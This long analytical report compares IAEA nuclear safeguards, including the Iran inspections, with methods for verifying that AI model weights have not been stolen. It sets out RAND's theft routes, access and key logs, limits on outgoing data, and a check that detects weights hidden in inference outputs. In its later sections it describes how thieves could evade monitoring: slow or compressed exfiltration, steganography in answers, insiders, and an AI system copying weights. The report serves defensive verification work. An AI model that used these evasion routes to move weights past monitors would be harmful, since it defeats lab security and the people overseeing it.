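Experience supports the sceptics. At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, the material unaccounted for had grown to about 69 kg of plutonium by 1994. The operator spent $100 million on cleaning out and replacing equipment before it announced, in late 1996, that the figure was below 10 kg. At the Thorp plant in Britain, whose operator had described its near-real-time accounting as fully operational, a pipe leaked 190 kg of plutonium into the building. The first sign of the leak came from the accounts, but only eight months after it began. As far as anyone knows, none of this plutonium left either site, but the cases show that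 a loss of many significant quantities can go unexplained for months or years at a plant with professional inspectors.

The inspectors could catch smaller losses by accepting more false alarms. Lyman favoured this in 2005, arguing that people had accepted far stricter airport screening after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2014, writing with Kuperman and Sokolow, he gave more weight to the risk that operators who get many false alarms will start to ignore them or switch the system off. The definition should include the false-alarm rate whichever view is right, because a detection probability means little without it.

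### A copied file leaves the books in balance

A lab could keep a register of its weights much as a plant keeps accounts of its plutonium. If the lab starts the year with 12 copies of a model, makes 5 more for new servers, deletes 3 and counts 14 at the end, the register balances. The lab can also compute a short fingerprint of each file to confirm that all 14 copies are exact, so the register has none of the 1% error found in a reprocessing plant's accounts.

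Now suppose that an intruder copied the model in June. The lab still counts 14 intact files. A thief who takes a fuel assembly has to hide the gap, and the IAEA's list of concealment methods consists largely of ways to do that, such as dummy assemblies, material borrowed from another plant for the day of the inspection, and falsified records. Copying a file leaves no gap, so the register balances whether or not a theft took place and is not evidence either way.

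Counting the copies still shows the verifier which machines hold the weights, and it can reveal a surplus. If the lab counts 15 files where the register allows for 14, someone made a copy without recording it. In nuclear accounts, a surplus is usually a measurement error, and inspectors worry more about a shortfall. A surplus is more alarming for weights, because an intruder may have prepared a copy on the lab's systems before sending it out. Once the intruder has deleted that copy, the verifier has to rely on other traces, such as network records.

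For declared nuclear material, inspectors can calculate how much checking they need for a given detection probability. For undeclared material, they rely on expert judgement of all the information they have, as the Belfer Center's analysis explains. With weights, the verifier must rely on this less exact expert judgement for nearly the whole task, even for copies that the lab has declared.

### The lab that does not know, and the lab that does

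A state can divert nuclear material from a plant, or an insider can steal it. Kuperman and colleagues treat both as risks, but Lyman points out that the IAEA has no formal authority over insider theft, which each state is responsible for preventing. The Agency therefore aims its methods mainly at a government that knows what it is hiding. Inspectors look for contradictions in the government's account and grow more suspicious if it refuses them access.

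A lab whose weights were stolen without its knowledge would pass these tests. Its staff would answer consistently because they believed what they said, and they would have no reason to keep the verifier out of any room. An honest manager of a nuclear plant has accounts that might reveal a large theft, and the IAEA's reporting codes include one for losses through theft. The lab's manager has nothing to report until someone discovers the intrusion.

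A lab's declaration is evidence of what the lab knows, and its value depends on how hard the lab has looked. "We know of no theft" is stronger evidence from a company that has spent months going through its records than from one that has never checked. The verifier should ask what the lab believes and what it has done to check.

A lab that knows of a theft and conceals it is a different problem, closer to the one the IAEA was built for. The lab has to maintain a false story, so the verifier can look for contradictions, such as a security firm's invoice for an investigation the lab never mentioned, or passwords replaced across the whole company overnight. The lab also controls most of the evidence and can delete it, which is a reason to store copies of important records where the lab can't alter them. From outside, an unaware lab and a silent one can look the same for a long time. Citing a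 2024 newspaper report, Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, describes an attacker who got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and took information about how the company develops its technology.

A lab that would rather not know whether its weights were stolen, and closes an inquiry as soon as the findings look bad, falls between the two. An agreement should therefore require labs to report suspected thefts as well as confirmed ones.

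The definition should also treat a copy as unauthorised unless the agreement allows it, even if the lab's management has approved it. Otherwise, if a lab's chief executive sent the weights to an allied government, the copy would not count as stolen, because the company had authorised it. Such a transfer is the closest thing to a state diverting its own plutonium.

### What else the definition has to settle

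The claim must specify which models it covers. Developers save intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and one from the last weeks may be nearly as capable as the finished product. A version from before the developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests may be more useful to a thief than the one on sale. Developers also make smaller models from their largest ones, as Google does with its Gemini Flash series. A claim about "the released model" would leave all of these out. The verifier could instead cover every version above an agreed level of capability and set stricter terms for the most capable, much as the IAEA aims to detect diversion of separated plutonium within a month but allows a year for low enriched uranium.

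The period matters too, because a claim about a single year leaves out earlier thefts. If a model's training begins after the agreement takes effect, the verifier can cover everything from the first checkpoint to the date of the statement. The claim then means that no unauthorised copy has ever left, which comes close to the "all" in the IAEA's broader conclusion. For older models the verifier has no such starting point, and should say so.

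A thief might also take the weights in pieces. If half of the file leaves in December and the other half in January, an annual statement that no complete copy left would be true for both years. The IAEA has the same difficulty with small diversions that add up, and one of its responses is to keep a running total of material unaccounted for over several periods. A verifier should likewise add up the pieces over the life of the model. It also has to decide how small a piece can be and still matter, and file size is a poor guide. A compressed copy with less precise numbers may take up a quarter of the space and work almost as well. If a lab built its model by adjusting a public one, a thief may need only a small file containing the adjustments.

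The claim should cover insiders, even though their access is legitimate. In January 2026 a US court convicted Linwei Ding of taking large amounts of confidential information from Google while he worked there in 2022 and 2023. Much of it concerned the company's AI chips, Toner says. Such an employee is not an intruder, so the claim that "no intruder copied the weights" could be true even if an employee had copied them. It is simpler to define the forbidden act as making the copy, whoever or whatever makes it. That definition would also cover a contractor or an AI system running inside the lab.

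Labs often run their models on other companies' computers, and some share weights with partners. When nuclear material moves, the IAEA compares the sender's record with the recipient's. The same check on a file would confirm that it arrived, but not that the recipient made only one copy. The verifier needs access to the cloud host and the partners as well, or the statement has to list the places it doesn't cover. Suppliers can be a weak point even when they hold no weights. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which provides training data to leading US labs.

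The material stolen from OpenAI, Google and Mercor in these cases was valuable, but on Toner's account none of it was model weights. A statement that nobody had copied the weights could therefore have been true, yet readers might feel misled by it. The definition therefore has to say whether it covers other secrets, above all algorithmic secrets, which are the methods and practical know-how used to design and train a model. The weights of a leading model probably fill several terabytes, whereas an algorithmic secret may be a single sentence, and researchers carry such sentences in their heads when they change jobs. No verifier could give credible assurance that no such sentence had left a company with thousands of employees. The IAEA's conclusion has a similar limit. It is about nuclear material, and according to the Belfer Center's analysis, in most cases the Agency could not specifically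 assure anyone that a state has done no work on weapon design. The claim about weights should exclude algorithmic secrets, and the exclusion should be stated next to it.

### Why imitation is a separate claim

In distillation, a developer uses the answers of a stronger model to train a weaker one. Companies distill their own models to make cheaper versions, and academics use distillation in research. In early 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each publicly described what they called distillation attacks by Chinese companies. Anthropic, which gave the most detail, attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its models, through over 24,000 accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

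The Senate Judiciary Committee took up distillation in April 2026, at a hearing on China's "theft of U.S. innovation". Toner, who heads a security research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, told the senators that the evidence of distillation was strong but that nobody can steal a whole model this way. Distillation lets a developer shorten or skip some steps in training its own model. She thought it was unclear from public information how much Chinese companies gain from distillation, and unlikely that it is the main reason they keep up. She also warned that focusing too narrowly on it could draw effort away from other threats, including theft of the weights.

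A verifier should treat weight theft and distillation separately, mainly because the evidence is so different. Someone who copies weights obtains a file that the lab never offers to customers who buy its model's answers. Distillation uses those purchased answers in a way the contract forbids. Each exchange may look like ordinary use, so the lab has to infer the customer's purpose from the pattern. Distillation also has no natural unit comparable to a working copy of the weights. Ten thousand answers might help a rival a little and ten million rather more, and without an agreed threshold, no one could say what it would mean for distillation to be absent.

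If training on a model's answers counted as stealing its weights, the statement would also be less useful. Any lab that sells access to a strong model should expect some customers to train on its answers. The verifier would therefore have to refuse almost every such lab, and a government could no longer tell from a refusal whether the weights had been stolen. Conversely, a reader who hears of an "attack" on a certified lab may assume that the certificate was wrong, even though the attackers only asked the model questions.

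However, a government that wants to keep a dangerous capability from spreading may not care how a rival got it, and a good enough imitation could do much of the same harm. This is a reason for a second statement, about distillation, with its own threshold and its own evidence, such as the lab's records of suspicious accounts. It would be weaker than the statement about weights, and probably just a claim that the lab looked for large-scale distillation and closed the accounts it found.

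Suppose an intruder copies the weights, uses the copy to generate training data for an imitation model, and then deletes the copy. This counts as theft, even though the new model has different weights and the stolen file no longer exists. The intruder made an unauthorised copy, so the claim that the weights have not been stolen is false, and it remains false after the deletion.

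## Step 2 in nuclear safeguards: searching for undeclared material and activities

Inspectors cannot visit every building in a country, so the IAEA first works out what a secret programme there would require. In a process called acquisition path analysis, staff list every technically plausible route by which the state could obtain material for a bomb. A route is technically plausible if the state could use it to produce at least one significant quantity within five years. Staff break each route into steps, estimate how long the steps would take, and set an objective for detecting each one. According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), the analysis does not consider whether the state wants a weapon. It also excludes the design of the bomb.

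### Three routes in one state

Suppose a state has declared a research reactor and a plant that converts uranium from one chemical form to another. It has no declared plant for enriching uranium or for separating plutonium from used fuel. The staff might find these three routes (the times are invented):

| Route | Steps | Estimated time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used fuel | Take used fuel from the reactor and build a secret reprocessing line (12 months), separate the plutonium (4), make metal (2) | 18 months |
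| Hidden targets | Take uranium from the conversion plant and shape it into targets in a secret workshop (6), irradiate them in the reactor (24), separate the plutonium in a secret line (4), make metal (2) | 36 months |
| Centrifuges | Mine uranium in secret and build secret conversion and centrifuge plants (36), enrich the uranium (16), make metal (2) | 54 months |

The irradiation takes 24 months because this reactor can make 4 kg of plutonium a year in hidden targets, and a significant quantity is 8 kg. The state can build the reprocessing line during that time. All three routes fit within five years. If the state had few engineers and needed eight years for the centrifuges, the staff would set that route aside until the state's capabilities changed.

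The IAEA uses the hidden targets as an example. It would set four objectives: to detect the removal of uranium from the conversion plant, the making of targets, the misuse of the reactor, and the reprocessing. The staff then choose measures for each objective, more than one if possible. Inspections and accounts can show that uranium has left the conversion plant, but a secret workshop would not appear in the accounts. To find one, the staff have to rely on other information and on visits to places the state has not declared.

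The IAEA gives higher priority to objectives that cover several routes, such as detecting secret reprocessing, which occurs in two of the three routes in the example. It also gives priority to material that is close to weapons use, and considers how well it can meet each objective. Considering this is sensible for an agency with a fixed budget, but it could draw effort towards whatever is easiest to detect. The centrifuge route, which is the kind Iraq took, is the hardest of the three to detect and the only one that uses no declared material or plant.

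The time estimates are the weakest part of the method. They come mostly from expert judgement, and a state that already has foreign designs or trained staff may work much faster than the experts assume. The list of steps is more reliable, because any state that makes highly enriched uranium has to go through enrichment, however quickly it works.

The IAEA has analysed routes since the 1980s, but for a long time it used the results to write a checklist of inspection activities for each type of plant. The checklist left out the objectives, and inspectors concentrated on completing the activities. The newer approach includes the objectives, so staff can ask whether they could have detected a step on a route as well as whether they made the planned visits.

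### What the Additional Protocol adds

Without an Additional Protocol, a state reports mainly its nuclear material and the plants that hold it. Enriching uranium with centrifuges also requires machine shops, research teams and ore. According to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, a state with a Protocol must also declare the other buildings on its nuclear sites, its uranium mines and mills, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, and plants it has closed down. The Protocol also requires reports on exports of specified equipment and on the state's plans for its nuclear industry.

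A government with a secret enrichment plant will leave it out of its declaration, but must then make everything else it declares consistent with that omission. Suppose a factory can make 1,000 centrifuge rotors a year and the only declared enrichment plant needs 200. IAEA staff can ask where the other 800 went. They can also compare one state's exports with what the recipient says it has. Baker adds that an undeclared building is more suspicious if the state had a duty to declare it, because states seldom have a peaceful reason to hide one.

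To follow up such questions, inspectors can request complementary access, a visit outside the routine inspections. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021), its purposes are to assure the absence of undeclared material and to resolve questions or inconsistencies in what a state has reported. The state normally gets at least 24 hours' notice, which is enough time to drive away a few cylinders of uranium but not to dismantle a hall full of centrifuges. If inspectors are already at a nuclear site for an inspection or to check a plant's design, they can ask to see any other place on the site with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances.

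Inspectors have the widest right of access on nuclear sites. They may ask to go anywhere in the country, but at a place the state has not declared, they may at first only take environmental samples. If the samples leave the question open, they can look around and use radiation detectors. A state that cannot give access must make every reasonable effort, without delay, to satisfy the IAEA at a neighbouring location or by other means. The IAEA may not check the wider declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so it has to choose which places to visit. When it has a question, it must normally let the state answer before it asks for access, which is fair to a state with an innocent explanation but also warns one that is hiding something. The IAEA can skip this step if the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

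States and companies worry that inspectors will learn their secrets. The Protocol therefore lets a state request managed access to protect commercial secrets or information that would help others make weapons, or to meet safety and security rules. At an enrichment plant, for example, the operator might cover the machines and switch off the screens, but let inspectors collect dust from the floor. The inspectors could then find out what the plant had enriched without learning how its machines work. These arrangements must not prevent the Agency from doing what is necessary to give credible assurance that the location has no undeclared material or activities.

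### What inspectors learn from dust

Even well-run plants that handle uranium or plutonium release tiny particles. To collect them, an inspector puts on fresh gloves, takes a square of clean cotton cloth from a sealed kit, wipes a surface where dust settles, such as a ledge or a ventilation grille, and seals the cloth in two bags. Without these precautions, a particle carried on a sleeve from another plant could ruin the result. The IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, screens the samples and sends some to laboratories in member states under code numbers, so that the analysts do not know which country the samples come from.

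A particle of uranium oxide one thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about five trillionths of a gram but contains roughly ten billion uranium atoms. That is enough for a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by weight, to measure the mix of isotopes. In natural uranium, 0.72% of the atoms are uranium-235. A higher share means that the uranium was enriched, and a lower share means that it comes from the tails left over from enrichment. Uranium-236 forms when uranium-235 absorbs a neutron without splitting, so a measurable amount of it shows that the uranium has been in a reactor. A particle with the natural mix may still have a chemical form that does not occur in ore. The Agency describes particles with any of these signs as anthropogenic, or man-made, in origin.

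The laboratories measure particles one at a time because an average can hide a single enriched particle. If a cloth holds 999 particles of natural uranium and one of the same size enriched to 60%, the average is 0.78%, which looks almost natural. Analysts can also estimate when plutonium was separated. One of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium at about 5% a year. Reprocessing removes the americium, so analysts can work out the date from how much has built up since. They used this method to tell that North Korea had carried out several reprocessing campaigns.

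A gram of fine uranium powder contains about 200 billion particles of the size described above. If a cleaning crew removes 99.999% of them, about two million remain in cracks and drains and under paint, and inspectors need to find only a few. To remove every trace, the crew has to take away the surfaces too, and perhaps the soil underneath.

Inspectors can't tell from a particle who brought it to a site or why. In 2003 they found highly enriched uranium particles on Iranian centrifuge equipment, which Iran said had come from abroad on second-hand parts. The IAEA later judged that the evidence on the whole supported this explanation for most of the particles. The agency therefore investigates unexpected results before drawing conclusions. Staff compare the particles with computer models of the state's declared processes. If the two don't match, staff first check for their own mistakes, such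 as a mislabelled sample or laboratory contamination. The IAEA says they then raise the matter with the state.

### Iran's undeclared sites

The IAEA has used all of these tools in Iran. In 2018 Israeli agents took an archive about a past weapons programme out of Tehran, and that September Israel's prime minister publicly named a warehouse in the city's Turquzabad district. In 2018 and 2019 the IAEA reviewed what it knew about Iran and still had questions about four places that Iran had never declared. It raised these questions with Iran in 2019 under both the safeguards agreement and the Protocol, which Iran was then applying voluntarily (IAEA, 2025). Inspectors visited three of the places in 2019 and 2020 and found man-made uranium particles at each.

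They had seen the fourth, Lavisan-Shian, much earlier. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) recall in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* that their institute published satellite images of demolition there. The IAEA used the images to request access in June 2004. By then Iran had cleared the site so thoroughly that inspectors could not take useful samples, and it refused them access to the rubble it had hauled away.

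The table lists the IAEA's findings, as Albright and colleagues report them, beside Iran's answers in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

| Site | What the IAEA believes Iran did there | Clean-up | First access and samples | Iran's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lavisan-Shian | Machined uranium metal in 2003 for neutron sources, which start the chain reaction in a bomb | 2003–2004 | 2004, no sampling possible | The city took the land for a road |
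| Varamin | Ran a pilot uranium conversion plant, 1999–2003 | 2004 | 2020, man-made uranium | A sodium sulphate works that closed in 2004 |
| Marivan | Tested explosives for a bomb in 2003 | 2019–2021 | 2020, man-made uranium | A former mine, used for disposing of old munitions |
| Turquzabad | Stored equipment and nuclear material, 2009–2018 | 2018–2019 | 2019, man-made uranium | A scrap store and warehouses |

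In an overall assessment requested by its Board, the Agency concluded in May 2025 that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan were part of an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that Iran carried out until the early 2000s (quoted in Reuters, *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material*, 2025). Albright and colleagues, who want the Board to refer Iran to the Security Council, think the word "structured" understates the work that continued in a looser form after 2003.

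The Agency also linked the sites through equipment and material. It believes Iran sorted the equipment from Varamin by contamination and usefulness, packed it into 13 containers and later stored it at Turquzabad. The uranium metal used at Lavisan-Shian probably came from about 10 kg that Iran had made in undeclared laboratory experiments. The IAEA can't tell whether Iran used up this metal, mixed it with declared material or still has it. The Agency cares about the metal as evidence of what Iran was doing and whether it declared everything. The metal would hardly matter as bomb material, since Baker gives the significant quantity for natural uranium as 10 tonnes, a thousand times as much.

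Iran denies having any undeclared material. The Permanent Mission of Iran says its investigators found signs of sabotage at Turquzabad and Varamin, which would explain the particles. It calls the documents and photographs forgeries supplied by Israel, and says the link between Varamin and Turquzabad is guesswork based on one poor satellite image. It also argues that the Board had already closed its consideration of past issues in 2015, and objects that the Agency raised new claims without first showing Iran the evidence.

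Some of these objections have merit. Inspectors found no sodium sulphate at Varamin, but the salt dissolves easily in water, and 16 years had passed. In its reply on Turquzabad, Iran also mentions uranium enriched to as much as 18% and says that neither side can explain its origin. A conversion plant does not enrich uranium, so the Agency's account of where the containers came from does not obviously explain the enriched material. A saboteur would also need very little powder to contaminate a building.

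But a sabotage theory would have to account for particles at three places that the IAEA had chosen for other reasons, all of which Iran had altered or cleared before or around the time the inspectors came. At Marivan, according to Albright and colleagues, Iran hastily razed the support buildings after the IAEA first asked for access, though Iran blames scrap-metal scavengers. The IAEA's judgement that Iran used undeclared uranium therefore seems well founded. Its more detailed account, which includes the number of explosive tests, depends much more on documents that Iran calls forged, so readers who cannot see them have reason to be less sure of it.

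The search also came too late to interrupt any activity at Varamin, where inspectors took samples some 17 years after the plant is thought to have stopped operating. The questions about Turquzabad and Varamin were still open in June 2025. Since then, as the IAEA (2026) has told Iran, it has also lacked the reports and access it needs to verify declared material at the affected plants.

### Satellite images, trade data and tips

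Most of what the IAEA knows about a state comes from the state itself. Around 2014 it received about 700,000 entries in nuclear accounting reports a year, but only about 2,100 Protocol declarations and 150 reports of refused requests to buy nuclear-related goods. Staff compare these with scientific papers, patents, company websites, trade statistics and satellite images, which the Agency bought from about 20 providers. They can sometimes also use records that have little to do with nuclear power. For example, some hospital radiotherapy machines contain depleted uranium as shielding, so staff check a state's declared uranium inventory against a database of radiotherapy centres.

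Satellite analysts look at a building's size, fences and heat. For example, snow may not settle on the roof of a building full of running machinery. Analysts can also use images to check what a government tells inspectors. Baker mentions a site in Iran where commercial images showed activity during a period when the government said there had been none. In Syria, the Agency asked about a suspicious material. The government said it was for shielding hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping papers listed its use as acid filtration. A false answer can be more useful than no answer because inspectors can check it.

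The most sensitive source is information from other states, often from their intelligence services. The IAEA describes it as a very small part of the information it uses, while Baker considers it irreplaceable for finding secret plants. Both can be right, because a single tip about a location may be more useful than thousands of correct accounting entries.

Iran's complaint about Israel reflects a general objection that governments pass on information for their own purposes, and may forge documents or hand over real ones selectively. The IAEA replies that it validates every item before acting on it and weighs it with everything else it knows. It has found some third-party information accurate and some not credible. It always approaches the state in question first, and says that the concern is resolved in most cases.

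This is a reasonable answer to the worry about planted information, especially where inspectors can take their own samples. If a tip about a warehouse is false, they will usually find nothing there. Selective information is harder to deal with. An intelligence service has little reason to report a friendly government, and the IAEA can't validate information it never receives. States with powerful enemies therefore probably get a more thorough search than states with powerful friends, even if the IAEA treats every tip the same way. The IAEA can make up for this only by doing its own analysis of routes, images and trade, which it does whether or not anyone has complained.

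### Searching without the Protocol

Baker divides the search into finding a reason to suspect a place and settling the suspicion. He argues that without a Protocol the IAEA has very little power to settle it. The Agency can ask the state for an explanation or demand a special inspection, but in practice it reserves special inspections for cases where it already has credible evidence of a violation, so it may have no practical way to test a tip. It did not carry one out in Syria even after Israel bombed a suspected reactor there.

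The record supports Baker. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities without the IAEA noticing, while they had comprehensive safeguards agreements but no Additional Protocol in force. Baker knows of no state that built or ran a secret plant for making nuclear material while it had a Protocol, though he adds that the Protocol is nearly untested in this respect. There is also a selection effect, since a government planning a secret plant has good reason not to sign.

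In its 2014 document, the IAEA maintains that it looks for undeclared activities in every state with a comprehensive agreement, including those without the Protocol, using whatever information it has. This worked in North Korea until the government refused access, which is the weakness Baker describes. The Agency withholds the broader conclusion from states without a Protocol, which also fits his argument.

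Baker's evidence also shows a limit of the Protocol itself. He counts four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities: Syria, North Korea, Iran and Iraq. In the first three it began mainly because of tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had special powers after the war. In none of them did it start mainly from its own routine work. With a Protocol, inspectors can get to a suspected place and take samples, but they often still need someone else to tell them where to look. (Almost all of these cases come from states without a Protocol in force, so they say less about how well the wider declarations work.)

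### What makes the search workable

Even with these limits, the IAEA can search for something specific. A state that wants highly enriched uranium or plutonium needs a physical plant with buildings, electricity, specialised machines and people to run them. It can hide or move the plant, but moving it takes lorries and leaves contaminated equipment that has to go somewhere, as the containers at Turquzabad probably did. The particles last for decades, so inspectors can find them long after the work has stopped.

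The number of necessary steps helps inspectors because a state has to hide all of them. Iran removed nearly everything that inspectors could have sampled at Lavisan-Shian, but the IAEA could still connect the site with others because evidence remained there. The uranium metal had come from a laboratory whose nuclear material accounts did not balance, and the housing for a neutron detector developed at Lavisan-Shian was identical to one used in a test at Marivan. A search for stolen model weights would have much less evidence of this kind, and for environmental sampling in particular, Baker sees "no obvious analogues for AI".

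## Step 2 at an AI lab: searching for a theft nobody has reported

Stealing weights doesn't leave dust that inspectors can sample, as nuclear work can, but every thief has to read the weights somewhere and get them out. A verifier can therefore plan a search as the IAEA does, by listing the possible routes to a theft and concentrating on the steps that many routes share. The list will be less reliable than a nuclear one, because attackers keep finding new ways into computer systems.

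### The routes and the security levels

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, drew up such a list from published cases and interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies. The list has 38 routes in nine categories. RAND included a route if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented on the route thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public. The table lists where a search might find traces of each category.

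| RAND's category | Example | Where a trace might remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running unauthorised code | Exploiting a flaw in software the lab has not updated | The attacked machine |
| Compromising credentials | Tricking an employee out of a password | Login records |
| Undermining access control | Exploiting a flaw in the system that checks logins | The access control system, whose own records may then be unreliable |
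| Bypassing the main security system | Finding a second, less protected copy | Perhaps nowhere, if nobody monitors that copy |
| AI-specific attacks | Tampering with machine-learning software | The software, records of queries |
| Unusual access to data or networks | Picking up signals that equipment gives off | Often nowhere in the lab |
| Physical access | Entering a data centre and attaching a device | Door records, cameras, the hardware |
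| Supply chain | Corrupting a product before the lab receives it | The product, the supplier's systems |
| Human intelligence | Bribing or threatening an employee | Colleagues' memories, ordinary access records |

Distillation belongs to the separate claim about imitation, although RAND counts it among the AI-specific attacks. A search for unreported thefts can leave out two of the physical routes, armed break-in and military takeover.

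The experts largely agreed on how feasible the purely digital routes are. They disagreed widely about physical access, suppliers, human intelligence and unusual access to networks, which are also the routes that computer records cover worst. They agreed mainly that the uncertainty about the AI-specific routes is large. RAND assumes that other routes exist that nobody in the field knows about, so a verifier who has worked through all 38 can't claim to have covered every route.

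RAND also defined five security levels by the attackers a system could probably stop. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 2 stops most professionals who attack opportunistically. Level 3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders, level 4 stops most operations by leading cyber powers, and level 5 stops most top-priority operations by the most capable states. In 2024 RAND judged that no lab could yet reach level 5. RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), keeps this scale for weights and adds a second one for algorithmic secrets. It notes that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 on one scale and level 2 on the other, so a verifier who hears that a lab is "at level 4" should ask which scale that refers to.

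A lab's security level indicates what evidence a verifier can expect to find, as well as how well the weights are protected. At level 2, researchers may have several untracked copies of the weights on the internal network, as long as the lab protects all of them and either prevents or regularly looks for copies that break the rules. The verifier therefore has to find the copies before it can investigate what happened to them. At level 3, the lab keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and staff can't simply make another copy. A high level makes theft less likely, but it is not evidence that no theft took place, and RAND did not intend its levels as a standard for judging compliance.

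### Who opened the weights

Even at level 1, the lab records which account accessed the weights and when. It also encrypts the weights, so a program needs a key to read them, and the system that manages the keys can record each use. This gives the verifier two records to compare with the lab's list of approved work. If the key system released the key 212 times in March and the lab approved 209 jobs, someone has to explain the other three releases.

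These logs can reveal a stolen password used at an odd hour, or a program that had no reason to read the weights. However, they identify the account, not the person using it. They also record that the file was opened, but not what happened next. A server must hold the weights in usable form the whole time it runs the model, and the key log has no entries for that period. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing, in which the chip keeps the weights encrypted outside a protected area and runs only approved code inside it. In 2024 the technique was not yet ready for routine use on AI chips.

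The lab controls all of these records. At level 2, RAND asks for a log that staff can add to but not edit. At level 4, it asks for hardware that enforces this, such as a one-way data link to a separate network. An outside verifier would do better to have the entries sent straight to its own storage, though that doesn't help with a system that keeps no log.

Level 4 also requires the lab to define a small set of normal behaviours and to investigate everything else. Once staff understand an unusual event, they either treat it as a breach or add it to the normal set. The verifier should read the history of those additions, because each one is an anomaly that staff decided was not a breach.

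### How much data left the building

Outgoing traffic is usually encrypted, but its volume is still visible, and weights are large. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up a terabyte, so sending a full copy at 10 megabits a second takes a little over nine days.

A thief could take a compressed copy, so RAND counts only four bits, or half a byte, per parameter. Many large models also consist of specialised parts, and a thief with only a quarter of the weights might still gain dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises labs to assume that a useful copy is at most a tenth of the model's actual size.

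| What the thief needs | Size | Time at 10 megabits a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full copy | 1,000 GB | 9.3 days |
| Copy at half a byte per parameter | 500 GB | 4.6 days |
| A quarter of that smaller copy | 125 GB | 28 hours |
| A tenth of the full copy | 100 GB | 22 hours |

Suppose that the only copy of a model sits in a research cluster with a single outside connection, and that complete, untampered records show 60 gigabytes leaving over that connection since the lab trained the model. Then no useful copy left over that connection, even under RAND's cautious assumption. This is the strongest evidence in the search because the verifier doesn't have to know what the 60 gigabytes were or how skilled the thief might be. If the records show three terabytes, the volume alone can't rule out a theft, and the verifier must account for the traffic item by item.

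A slow connection is not enough by itself. At 10 megabits a second, a line in constant use carries 39 terabytes a year, or 39 full copies of a one-terabyte model. RAND proposes that a level 4 lab use hardware to limit the yearly total to a small share of the weights, for example 5%. For the same model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, an average of about 13 kilobits a second. The verifier could inspect such a limit instead of relying on the lab's records. But it would have to track the total across years, because two years of permitted transfers reach the 100 gigabytes in the last row of the table. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits work and whether a lab could tolerate them.

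The verifier should also add up permissions that look small individually. As an illustration for level 3, RAND suggests giving approved researchers a gigabyte of output a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. Together, those accounts could take out 600 gigabytes a year, which is more than a terabyte model would occupy if its weights were stored at half a byte each.

"Complete" is the hardest condition to meet, since it covers backup lines, maintenance connections and anything wireless. At level 4, RAND calls for the lab to run harmless software that tries to send data out of the protected area. The verifier can use the same test to check the records. If the test data gets out and the records don't show it, the records are incomplete.

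Even perfect traffic records can rule out theft only over the network they cover. They don't show someone carrying the weights out on a drive. To check for that, the verifier needs door records, camera footage and an inventory of disks by serial number, and it has to inspect the machines. RAND's level 4 bans phones, laptops and memory sticks near the weights and has the lab remove USB ports or fill them with glue. A verifier can see that a port is glued, but the glue is evidence only for the time since someone applied it. Traffic records are also not enough when the lab itself sends the weights to a new data centre, because a full copy leaves with permission and the verifier then has to search there too.

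### Weights hidden in the answers to customers

A volume bound fails for the servers that answer customers, because these must send out a great deal of data, often hundreds of gigabytes a day. An attacker who controls such a server could hide pieces of the weights in answers that read normally. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, worked out how to limit this. (One of the authors works at Anthropic.)

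The method relies on how a language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each position, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software uses those probabilities to pick one at random. The random numbers come from a starting number called the seed. Anyone who has the same model, prompt, settings and seed can repeat the pick and should get the same token. In practice, small differences remain because chips round numbers, and the order in which they add them up depends on how busy the server is. In the experiments, these differences could change only about 2% of tokens.

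The lab logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate, well-protected server takes a random sample and checks how likely an honest run would have been to produce each token. This takes less computing time than generating the answer, because the server already has the whole text and can check all positions at once. An attacker who changes many tokens will set off the check. To avoid that, the attacker can change tokens only at the few positions where an honest server might have chosen differently.

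As a rough calculation, suppose a model has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, so a free choice among them can carry 17 bits. If the check accepts only one token at 98% of positions and either of two at the rest, the choice can carry an average of just 0.02 bits per token, about 0.1% as much.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the check on four public models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. On the largest model, the check cut the information an attacker could extract to less than 0.5%. At that rate, stealing a terabyte model that sends out a terabyte of answers a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

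The paper reports the rate of false alarms inconsistently, as 0.01% in the list of contributions but as below 1% in the abstract. If the rate applies to single tokens, which are what the check classifies, an honest answer of 500 tokens would contain about five false alarms at 1%. At 0.01%, only about one such answer in 20 would contain any, which a security team could handle much more easily.

Even the better figure doesn't support an annual statement by itself. At a terabyte a day, 0.5% of a year's answers comes to 1.8 terabytes, more than a full copy of the model. The 0.5% is an upper limit, and according to the paper a real attacker would probably achieve much less. But the tests used ordinary prompts, so they don't show how much an attacker could gain by choosing prompts that make the model less predictable. The tested models were also far smaller than the trillion-parameter example,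 and the tests didn't cover the common speed-up in which a small model drafts text for a larger one.

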